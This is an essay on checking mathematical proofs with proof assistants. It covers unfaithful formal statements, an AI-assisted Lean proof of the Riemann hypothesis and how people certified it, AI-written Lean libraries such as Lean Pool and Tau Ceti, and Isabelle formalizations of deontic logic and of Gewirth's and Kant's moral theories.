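  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if n is a natural number and at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

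It would not be enough to require that c is positive, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is also a counterexample. Both a and b have to be positive, and then c is automatically positive too:

```
∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts Buzzard's faulty version as a definition because a definition can describe a false claim, but nobody can prove that claim. As with the theorem about compact sets, a version that is too weak would be more dangerous. With n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3, for example, a proof would compile but cover only a case known since Fermat's time.

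To catch such slips, Prove2Me gives an AI agent only the Lean code and has it translate the code back into ordinary mathematics. A person then compares the translation with the original. In one case the translation showed that the Lean statement did not require n to be at least 3 and therefore included n = 0. Such checks are necessary because unfaithful statements are common. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the formal statements that had proofs were faithful.

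Anyone who knows Lean can read a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, is far harder to state. Mathlib does not yet have some of the necessary definitions, such as the cycle class map, which connects geometric shapes with algebraic data about the space that contains them. When Buzzard wrote the post, a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. A mistake in any of the definitions could change the statement's meaning, so experts would have to check them before knowing what a proof had established.

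In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and by Buzzard's count 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, or 13%, the mismatch is easier to see, because the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard had no reason to expect the other formalizations to fail the tests, but many had not yet been checked against all four.

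### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines in all, and had no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained that written versions had come to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

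The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and there is a standard way to extend it to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and all the other negative even numbers. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib already had a formal statement of this. An equivalent version looks like this:

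```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula for the negative even numbers uses n + 1 instead of n because n can be 0, the same convention that caused the problem in the Fermat example.

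The formal Riemann hypothesis includes the condition that s is not 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, and Mathlib gives it a junk value, as it does for 1/0. If that value were 0, then s = 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part. Without the condition, the formal statement would then be false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that formalized the zeta function and related functions in Mathlib and stated the Riemann hypothesis there. Mathlib therefore had a statement of the hypothesis more than a year before there was a proof to defend or attack, and neither Alpöge nor Claude had chosen the wording.

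The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which answers each of Buzzard's four questions.

**The statement.** The communities could point to the definition in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.

**Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. This takes a powerful computer. Schiller needed 52 hours on a machine with 20 processor cores (*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, 2026).

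A file can give its own definition a familiar name, so a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` might be about something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis without proving it. Two independent programs found that its statement was the same as that of Alpöge's theorem.

Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step of the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. All of these checks used an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, in case the original files contained malicious code.

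Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows how much reading this saves. The complete proof depends on 1,468,418 declarations, the definitions and theorems that make up a Lean project. The file that states the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems depends on only 51,692, all of which, except the statements themselves, come from Lean, Mathlib and the packages Mathlib uses. People have to trust that those definitions mean what they should, but the checkers verify the rest. Many of the definitions, such as the one for complex numbers, had also been used for years in unrelated work.

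Some readers still worried about the other 1.4 million declarations. A critic named Nielsen found that the proof passes through a condition that is supposed to describe some geometry but that the code defines simply as `True`. Nielsen concluded that the proof was empty. Schiller compiled the code, confirmed that the condition is there and explained why the conclusion does not follow, using a small example:

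```
structure Certificate (n : Nat) where
  geo : True
  arithmetic : n = 2 + 3
```

A certificate for the number n consists of a trivial part, called `geo`, and a proof that n = 2 + 3. Anyone who has a certificate for 5 can conclude from the proof alone that 5 = 2 + 3, so the trivial part does no harm. Schiller traced all of the Riemann proof's dependencies and found no sign that Lean extracts information from the trivial condition as it passes from step to step. This method could miss some indirect uses, but the kernel would have checked those too.

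If Mathlib had defined the zeta function so that it was never zero, the formal Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true, and a proof of it would be worthless. This is why the experts' work on the statement mattered much more than how readable the proof's steps were.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It has the same theorem statements, so the volunteers could reuse the file they had written for the original. It passed every check the next day, according to Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

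Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof succeeds. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove and takes some of its material from the Lean code. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao ranks three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how "digested" they are, and he puts the Riemann proof last.

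### Was Mathlib necessary?

AI systems do not need Lean to find proofs. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, whereas people had translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof when it earned a silver-medal score in 2024. More than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release also included no Lean code.

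Lean may still help with the search. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partly finished Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations. In August 2026, Claude found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote the result up as a paper, which two of the company's mathematicians studied. Anthropic says that Claude and another employee produced a Lean version in parallel.

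Checking that a proof is correct is a separate problem, and it gets harder as proofs get longer. An Olympiad solution usually takes a few pages, so an experienced grader can check it in an afternoon. OpenAI had to retract three of its several hundred October papers because of a sign error, which is the kind of mistake Lean's kernel would catch. None of the three had Lean code. The other papers may contain mistakes that nobody has found yet.

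AI can also check proofs written in ordinary language. On the day that Alpöge released the Riemann proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a different proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. This is an impressive way to find errors and may make formal checking less important for ordinary papers, but it is less useful for showing that a proof has no errors. If the models had found nothing wrong in Masullo's draft, mathematicians would have had some reason to trust it, but far less than they have to trust a proof that several independent kernels accepted.

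DeDeo and Duede's warning that a formal proof need not follow the informal one also applies to AI-written papers. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. It finds that the Lean version does not correspond to the written argument, so the Lean check is not evidence that each step of the written argument is right. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because Alpöge released only the Lean version.

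So a formal proof was the only practical way to establish the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but it did not necessarily have to use Mathlib. Hales says that in January 2026 Josef Urban used AI to formalize large parts of a topology textbook in two weeks, in a proof assistant with a different logic. Isabelle and Mizar also have large libraries.

Perhaps AI could even have rebuilt the parts of Mathlib that it needed. The Fermat project produced more than a million lines a day, and at that rate Claude could match Mathlib's length in two or three days. This comparison is too favorable to Claude, because its code was much more repetitive and much less general than Mathlib, and because it may have learned to write Lean partly from Mathlib. Still, saving time may soon be the least important thing a library does for the strongest systems.

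A shared library would still help people and AI systems use one another's work. In October 2026, *An asymptotic Jensen-Polya criterion for GRH* presented a theorem that a system called AxiomProver had formalized. According to the paper's appendix, the code includes a proof adapted from Anthropic's Fermat project, which was possible because both build on Mathlib. The appendix also lists the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib needed to repeat the check.

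The vetted definitions would be the hardest part to replace. Claude could have written its own definition of the zeta function in minutes, probably correctly, but mathematicians would have had to examine that definition and everything it depends on before accepting the proof. They could skip this for the Riemann hypothesis because the definition was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted the statement. For a proof of the Hodge conjecture, they would first have to examine the 10,000 lines that Mathlib does not yet have.

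## Lean Pool and Tau Ceti: libraries written by AI

Kontorovich (2025) complains in *The Shape of Math To Come* that he cannot even state most of the theorems he cares about in Lean, because the formal libraries lack the definitions. He works in analytic number theory, and he thinks the libraries would have to grow by orders of magnitude before he could use them for research. He also doubts that people could write that much by hand. If mathematics grows exponentially at a rate δ and formal libraries grow at a lower rate ε, the share of mathematics in the libraries after t years is proportional to e^(−(δ − ε)t), so they never catch up. Kontorovich believes that δ is currently greater than ε and that only automation can change this.

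The inequality looks wrong for Mathlib's early years. Mathlib grew ninefold between December 2019 and October 2025, or roughly 45% a year, and the mathematical literature surely did not grow that fast. But Mathlib's growth is slowing in percentage terms. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, puts the library at about 2.5 million lines in September 2026, a quarter more than eleven months earlier, and Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes its growth as linear. A library that adds the same amount every year will eventually fall behind any literature that grows exponentially, and AI has made the literature grow faster.

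A gap in Mathlib can make a formal proof much longer. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The new argument is short, but it uses class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib did not contain. According to Asher, a Lean version that assumed two results from class field theory took about 33,000 lines, while the version that assumed nothing took 1.2 million.

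In *sloplib*, a February discussion on the Lean community's chat site, Buzzard (2026) asked what would go wrong if AI wrote the missing material, badly, in a separate copy of Mathlib. He guessed that fewer than 1,000 new definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every field, and that AI might supply them in months, while people would need several years. He expected people to explain why this was a bad idea, and they did. By October, two projects were trying something similar.

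### Lean Pool

Vasily Ilin and Justin Asher created Lean Pool at a University of Washington hackathon. It is an archive of finished Lean projects. People submit their own work, and AI agents search for other projects whose licences allow copying.

A project must be a complete formalization of a named, known result. It may not contain gaps or use any axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It also needs a card that names the authors and the original source, records whether people or AI wrote the proofs, and gives the main results in ordinary language. In September 2026, Ilin counted 211 projects with 3,228,485 lines between them, including blanks and comments, which makes the archive longer than Mathlib. AI had written 102 of the projects and people 70, and the other 39 were mixed. Only 18 people had contributed code to the archive directly, compared with 770 for Mathlib, but this leaves out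 the authors of projects that someone else imported. (Ilin wrote one page of the paper himself, and AI produced almost all of the rest.)

An AI reviewer compares the formal statements with the result that the project advertises. It also looks for missing credit, duplicate definitions and unnecessary code. Early reviews had a median estimated price of 20 cents. Six reports from a newer version of the service, which the project later paused, had a median price of $89 at list prices. Most reports recommended acceptance. Nobody independently graded the reports, so we can't tell how many unfaithful statements got through.

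New versions of Lean and Mathlib break old proofs, and this is where an archive written by AI might be expected to collapse. When a new version appears, a program builds every project with the new software and notes which ones fail. It assigns each failure to an AI agent, collects the repairs for review, and then builds the whole archive again. Ilin lists the damage for all six updates so far. For the first five, Ilin reconstructed the figures by building the old code with the new software. ("rc" marks a release candidate, a trial version.)

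| Lean update | Projects tested | Projects that broke | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 | 75% |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 | 64% |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 | 70% |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 | 13% |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 | 2% |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 | 51% |

The agents got the archive working again after each update, although the last one needed more work after the first round of repairs. This is an achievement, because few people would volunteer to fix a hundred strangers' projects every few weeks.

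In "Merely true", the separate library that Morrison and Commelin proposed, maintainers would instead delete every file that no longer compiled after an update and hope that somebody repaired and restored it. In Buzzard's discussion, Floris van Doorn called this the proposal's "most genius rule", because it would show which AI proofs are robust and give people a reason to build repair tools. But thequantummilkman worried that large parts of the library would regularly vanish. Lean Pool's record supports this worry, since its first update alone would have removed files from 44 of the 59 projects under that rule.

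Agents also shorten proofs, which programmers call golfing, and try to make them compile faster. Ilin measured five such changes to the archive, which together removed about 114,000 lines, or 3.5% of its size in September. One cut the archive's build time by 5.8%, but another increased it by 5.4%, so shorter proofs don't always compile faster. Work on single projects sometimes achieved more. The compile time for a result about quantum computing fell from 142 seconds to 86. Still, Buzzard had imagined AI proofs ten times as long as an expert's, and if that is anywhere near right, agents still have a lot left to shorten.

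Other work uses the archive. The archive's proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, in additive combinatorics, relies on an entropy library that was already in the archive, and a theorem about subgroups builds on archived results about graphs. Ilin also cites LeanEval, an audit of research-level formalizations in which Lean Pool was the most reused outside repository. That is encouraging, but the amount of reuse could still be modest. According to Lean Pool (2026), the archive's own description, most of the projects are independent of one another, so two of them may define the same object differently.

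### Tau Ceti and the list of simple groups

Tau Ceti is meant to be a single connected library like Mathlib. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, are incubating it. People write roadmaps, which are plans for formalizing a whole area of mathematics. AI agents write the code, and other agents use human-written rubrics to check it for statements that don't match the intended mathematics, statements that are true for trivial reasons, and proofs that only move the difficulty elsewhere. Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions but doesn't send it any code, so it adds nothing to Mathlib's review queue.

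Its weak point is definitions. In the February discussion, Alex Meiburg predicted that a library with no human checks would soon contain meaningless definitions and that later agents would build on them, compounding the nonsense. In a small test, Buzzard asked a cheap version of Claude to define a connected reductive group, an object central to modern number theory, and it left out the hardest condition without attempting it. Models have improved since then, and reductive groups are now on one of Tau Ceti's roadmaps. The project still describes AI-written definitions as "a priori, untrustworthy", and its organizers hope to earn trust in them by proving many more theorems that use them.

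The classification of finite simple groups is a good test of that hope. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, which do not break down any further, much as whole numbers break down into primes. In clock arithmetic, for example, a six-hour clock breaks down into a two-hour clock and a three-hour clock. The classification lists all the finite simple groups. They are the clocks with a prime number of hours, the alternating groups (half the shuffles of a pack of five or more cards), sixteen further infinite families, and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

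The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to some 15,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, the most substantial of which concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that their proof avoids it by taking another route.

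With invented names, the formal statement looks roughly like this, where `∨` means "or":

```
theorem classification (G : Type) [Group G] [Finite G] [IsSimpleGroup G] :
    PrimeCyclic G ∨ Alternating G ∨ LieType G ∨ Sporadic G
```

As with the Hodge conjecture, the difficulty is in the definitions. Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups, and the real statement and its definitions are in Tau Ceti. Buzzard explains in his November post on Xena that the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. He had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. By far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, he writes, is that Axiom's code proves it.

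That is better evidence than it sounds, because the theorem would be false if the list omitted any finite simple group. For example, if an agent had defined some other group in place of the Monster, the real Monster would be missing from the list and Lean could not have accepted a proof. Definitions that are too loose are harder to catch. If `Sporadic` were true of every group, the theorem would be trivial. The agents would probably have noticed that and written a one-line proof instead of 43 million lines, but a smaller mistake could go unnoticed. For example, a theorem of this form would still be true if the list included an extra group that isn't simple.

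A participant in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thought that the sporadic groups would be easy to define, but that the proof was so long that it would be hopeless for people to attempt it. The proof now exists, but people still need to check the definitions, which need not take years. A few group theorists who know Lean could read the 5,600 lines and compare them with independent work. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs fifteen of the sporadic groups and proves their orders and that they are simple. If someone proved that these match Tau Ceti's versions, eleven would remain to be checked, including the Monster.

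### The sphere-packing code

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that a formalization has little value if nobody uses it. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a Lean proof of it is valuable only if it helps people do more mathematics, for instance by suggesting a generalization or a better definition. They expect Claude's 13 million lines to have little lasting value.

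Their other example is sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls together as densely as possible. Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions, and a team was already formalizing her work when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written version in February 2026. The team tried to clean up the AI's code, but soon found that this was more trouble than it was worth and threw the code away. It then formalized the eight-dimensional result again, still with a lot of help from AI. Hariharan's talk *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (2026), which uses the project as its main case, treats checking a proof and giving it a permanent form as separate tasks.

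Avigad and colleagues go further and write that a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than none. They fear it could waste millions of dollars and discourage good research. The sphere-packing case is only weak evidence for this, since the team lost some time but kept going. Bryan Wang raised a more plausible danger in Buzzard's discussion. Someone could formalize a theorem badly and move on, other people could lose interest because they would get no credit for doing it again, and nobody would write a usable version. Tau Ceti's organizers have tried to prevent this by promising to delete material that gets in the way of a student's project.

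Some objections in that discussion had little to do with code quality. Patrick Massot was willing to assume that AI could one day write a better Mathlib than people can, and called the prospect a dystopia. In his view, people do pure mathematics for the pleasure of understanding it and building something together, and a library that AI wrote for them would destroy that. This is a reason for people to keep writing Mathlib, but an AI-written library could still be useful to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

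Marcin Pilipczuk hoped that computer-science conferences would one day require a Lean proof with every paper, because reviewers don't have time to read fifty-page appendices. Terence Tao described the Equational Theories Project, which settled 22 million questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. Computers found almost all of the proofs, and very few were instructive. Tao thought such work could complement ordinary mathematics as experiments complement theory, but he would not use it as a substitute.

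### Can AI fix the code later?

Kontorovich gave the best reply to the critics in Buzzard's discussion. He listed the steps in formalizing a theorem, from choosing definitions and testing them on small lemmas to generalizing and tidying up, and asked which of them AI could never learn. One agent could write a bad library, and others could shorten the proofs, improve the structure and move everything to the right place. AINTLIB, a number-theory library, already works somewhat like this. A coordinating Claude agent updates Mathlib and hands out tasks, and other agents clean up code, generalize theorems or break long proofs into parts.

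He also passed on an argument from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy that "math is robust". If a definition is wrong, some theorem that should follow from it won't, and whoever is trying to prove that theorem will fix the definition. The classification shows how powerful this kind of correction can be. But it depends on people agreeing about which theorems should be provable, and moral philosophers would often disagree about that, just as they disagree about what counts as a lie.

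Fixing code later can also take more work than starting again, as the sphere-packing team found. Markus de Medeiros described a similar case in the February discussion. Someone had used AI to translate Iris, a system for reasoning about programs, into Lean in stages, each building on the last. The early stages were tolerable, but the later ones were full of enormous proofs, and de Medeiros planned to rewrite the code himself. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026), a review of the October post, reports the post's view that leaving bad code to "fix it later" is counterproductive.

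The two sides have similar goals. Asher wants to formalize all known mathematics now, which by one estimate would take ten billion lines, but he concedes that the Fermat code is hard to build on. The code also takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib. He wants one public library that defines each concept once. Avigad and colleagues want much the same, think that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, and ask people to support Tau Ceti. The two sides differ mainly on how much mess to accept along the way and how firmly mathematicians should control the standards.

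The strongest sign that AI can write a library for others to use came in November, when Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports a length of about 16 million lines and contrasts the library with the classification, which served a single theorem. The library is only a month old, so it is too early to know how much people will use it. Axiom's agents also started from a great deal of human work. Hundreds of mathematicians had spent two decades on the original text, which states every assumption and links every step to the results it depends on. Axiom says the job was also possible only because of the years people had already put into Mathlib. Ethics has no text comparable to the Stacks Project for an AI system to translate, since its encyclopedias and handbooks, though good,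 mostly survey rival positions.

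## Gewirth's and Kant's moral theories in a proof assistant

Ethics has no equivalent of the Stacks Project, but some philosophers have tried to derive a supreme moral principle step by step, and a proof assistant can check the steps. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves if they deny that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. Immanuel Kant argued that people may act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Researchers have formalized versions of both theories in Isabelle. They first had to add a logic of obligation, because Isabelle has no built-in notion of "ought".

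### Obligations as sets of possible worlds

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its standard version imagines a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could be, and counts some of them as ideal. "It ought to be that p" is true if p is true in every ideal world. This works well until somebody does something wrong. Take four sentences:

1. You ought not to harm anyone.
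2. If you harm someone, you ought to apologise.
3. If you harm no one, you ought not to apologise.
4. You harm someone.

Philosophers call the rule about apologising for harm a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after someone has violated a duty. All four sentences could be true together, but they contradict each other in standard deontic logic. In the ideal worlds you harm no one and so don't apologise, which means you ought not to apologise. But you have harmed someone, so you also ought to apologise. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that rules out such conflicts, and anything follows from the resulting contradiction.

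The second sentence becomes trivially true if, to try to avoid this, we read it as "it ought to be that, if you harm someone, you apologise", because nobody harms anyone in the ideal worlds. For the same reason, "it ought to be that, if you harm someone, you burn their house down" is also true.

Dyadic deontic logic solves the problem by making "ought B, given A" a basic notion. One version, by the logician Lennart Åqvist, ranks possible worlds from better to worse. "You ought to apologise, given that you harm someone" is true if you apologise in the best worlds where you harm someone. You ought to harm no one because you harm no one in the best worlds overall. Both obligations can hold because they concern different sets of worlds.

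José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed another version, which the formalizations of Gewirth and Kant both use. It has no ranking. Instead, a relation called `ob` holds between two sets of worlds when the second is obligatory given the first, and five conditions limit which sets it can relate. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, showed how to write this logic in Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used form of Isabelle. A proposition becomes a function that returns "true" or "false" for each world, which amounts to the set of worlds where the proposition is true. With simplified names, the definitions look like this:

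```
not p         ≡  λw. ¬ (p w)
p and q       ≡  λw. p w ∧ q w
ought q | p   ≡  λw. ob p q
```

The notation `λw` means "for any world w". So "not p" is true at w if p is false at w, and "ought q, given p" is true if `ob` relates the set p to the set q. Isabelle's tools can then reason about obligations without modification. Sledgehammer searches for proofs, and Nitpick searches for models, which are small imagined situations in which a set of premises is true. If Nitpick finds a model, the premises are consistent. It can also find countermodels to invalid arguments.

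Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent also proved that a formula is valid in Carmo and Jones's logic exactly when its translation is valid in Isabelle's. The translation is therefore faithful, but Carmo and Jones could still be wrong about obligation.

### LogiKEy's three layers

LogiKEy is a framework for building moral and legal theories in this way. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) divides it into three layers. The bottom layer contains logics, such as those of Åqvist and of Carmo and Jones. The middle layer contains moral and legal theories written in those logics, and the top layer contains applications, such as software that checks whether an action complies with a theory. Each layer imports from the one below. If a theory gives absurd results in an application, its author can change the theory, or even the logic.

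The three researchers tested two logics on an example from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and if it processes them unlawfully, it must erase them. A separate agreement obliges the company to keep data that it has processed lawfully. In the example, the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. The example has the same structure as the one about harm. In standard deontic logic, Isabelle's tools derived a contradiction within milliseconds. They also proved an obligation to kill Mary, who appears in the example only as a name. In Åqvist's logic, Nitpick found a model of the premises and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary.

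Benzmüller and colleagues want to build a library of such logics and theories for others to reuse, which makes LogiKEy the closest thing in this field to a plan for a Mathlib of ethics. Its bottom layer is already useful, because few moral philosophers could write a deontic logic in Isabelle from scratch.

### A flaw in Carmo and Jones's logic

*First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, an early description of this work from 2018, calls Carmo and Jones's logic robust against contrary-to-duty cases. But Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, first published in 2017, proves that the logic handles them badly. The problem comes mainly from two of its five conditions. Under the first, an obligation survives in any narrower situation where you can still meet it. Under the second, if you ought to do B given A, then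 in any wider situation it ought to be that either A is false or you do B.

Suppose that you ought to harm no one, and take some unrelated act, such as singing.

1. You ought to harm no one.
2. By narrowing, you ought to harm no one, given that you either harm no one or don't sing.
3. By widening, you ought to either harm no one or sing.
4. By narrowing again, you ought to either harm no one or sing, given that you harm someone.
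5. If you harm someone, singing is the only way left to meet that obligation. So if you harm someone, you ought to sing.

The same argument shows that if you harm someone, you ought not to sing. These two obligations don't produce a formal contradiction, because the logic combines obligations only when they are compatible. The logic will therefore pass a consistency check, even though the obligations derived in it are useless as guidance for anyone who has violated a duty.

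Carmo and Jones revised their system in 2022, but *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) shows that the new version has a milder problem. Suppose that a student who gets an A or a B ought to get the A, and that one who gets a C or a D ought to get the C. The revised conditions then imply that a student who can't get an A ought to get a C, even if they could get a B. Kjos-Hanssen checked the results in Lean, so a proof assistant can help find flaws in a logic of obligation as well as build on one.

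Benzmüller and colleagues mention in their LogiKEy paper that Kjos-Hanssen found a limitation in the unrevised conditions. The formal versions of Gewirth's and Kant's theories use these conditions, so they have the same limitation. This doesn't necessarily make their proofs worthless, but neither theory could safely be used to guide an agent after it has violated somebody's rights.

### From acting for a purpose to rights

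Gewirth states his argument in the first person, from the point of view of someone who acts. Suppose that Ben decides to learn the piano. The main steps are these:

1. Ben acts voluntarily for a purpose that he has chosen. This makes him what Gewirth calls a prospective purposive agent.
2. He regards the purpose as good, at least in the sense that he values it enough to pursue it.
3. He needs freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all. He can't practise if he is starving or somebody has locked him up.
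4. He must therefore regard his freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. He must therefore claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. Every other agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has this right.

Gewirth calls the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to act in accord with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as his own. Gewirth thinks the argument needs no moral premise, and that an agent who rejects the rule therefore contradicts himself.

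In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) encode Gewirth's argument using a few basic terms, such as "a acts on purpose E", "E is good for a" and "b interferes with p". They define a right in terms of obligation, so a person has a right to freedom and well-being if it ought to be that nobody interferes with that person's having them.

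The first-person form also needs a way to handle "I", which refers to a different person for each speaker. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller took one from the philosopher David Kaplan, in whose logic the truth of a sentence depends on a perspective as well as a possible world. A sentence is true a priori in this logic if it is true from every perspective, as "I am here now" is.

Gewirth's own premises were not enough. The formal version also needed these:

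- Being an agent is an essential property, so anyone who is an agent is one from every perspective.
- If something is good for someone a priori, it ought to be the case, provided that it is possible.
- If something ought to be the case, it also ought to be possible. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller summarise this as "ought implies *ought to* can", which is a change to Kant's principle that ought implies can.
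- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is not possible in the circumstances.

With these additions, Isabelle verifies the argument. Automated tools found the small steps between the main ones, and a laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. Nitpick showed that the premises are consistent by finding a model with one perspective, one individual and two worlds. *Theory GewirthArgument*, the commented source file, has a weaker version of the result, in which each agent accepts only his or her own right, and a stronger one, in which each agent accepts everyone's.

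### What the added premises do

Formalizing Gewirth's argument exposed assumptions that a reader could easily miss, which is what supporters of formalization hope for. But the added premises also need checking, and two of them don't mean what they should.

The premise about interference is an equivalence, so if an avalanche traps Ben and makes his freedom impossible, it follows that some individual is interfering with his freedom. The proof uses this equivalence to get from "Ben's freedom and well-being ought to be possible" to "nobody ought to interfere with them".

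The premise about goodness causes more trouble. *Theory GewirthArgument* calls it the weakest implicit premise that its authors could find, but it is extremely strong. In the formal version it is a conditional obligation: for every possible state of affairs p and every individual a, p ought to be the case, given that p is a priori good for a. In Carmo and Jones's logic, "ought B, given A" is true only if A is true in at least one world. The premise therefore implies that, for every possible p and every a, "p is a priori good for a" is true in at least one world. That condition doesn't vary from world to world, so it is true in all of them, and every possible state of affairs, including Ben's starvation, is good for everyone.

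The published proof relies on this consequence. It gets its good purpose from the new premise and never uses the assumption that Ben acts on one. Without that assumption, one can still prove that Ben has his rights, and a stone would have them too if it were on the list of individuals. The same steps also prove that Ben ought *not* to have freedom and well-being, since it is possible for him to lack them. As with the singing example, the logic allows both obligations, so Nitpick reports no inconsistency.

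A simple repair would be to make the premise an ordinary implication: if something possible is good for someone a priori, then it ought to be the case. On paper the argument still works, and it now requires Ben to be an agent. If he is an agent, he is one from every perspective, so he has a purpose that he values from every perspective. He needs freedom and well-being for that purpose, so they are good for him a priori.

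The repaired version would still not answer the main philosophical objections to Gewirth. Critics have long attacked the step from needing something to having a right to it. A burglar needs freedom to carry out a burglary, but it doesn't obviously follow that other people ought to leave him free. In the formal version, this step is the premise about goodness, which turns a fact about what is good for someone into an obligation. Critics can reject that premise without disputing anything Isabelle has checked.

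The egoist also objects, "I want my freedom, and I can see why you want yours, but your needs give me no reason to do anything." Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that the step from "I" to everyone uses only logic. This is true of the stronger version, but the premise about goodness already covers every individual from every perspective. So from Ben's point of view, what is a priori good for Clara ought to be the case, which the egoist denies.

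### Kant's universal law

Kant's theory assesses maxims, the principles on which people see themselves as acting. His Formula of Universal Law permits you to act on a maxim only if you could also will that everyone act on it. The standard example is someone who needs money and borrows it by promising to repay it, though he doesn't intend to. If everyone in need of money did this, nobody would believe such promises.

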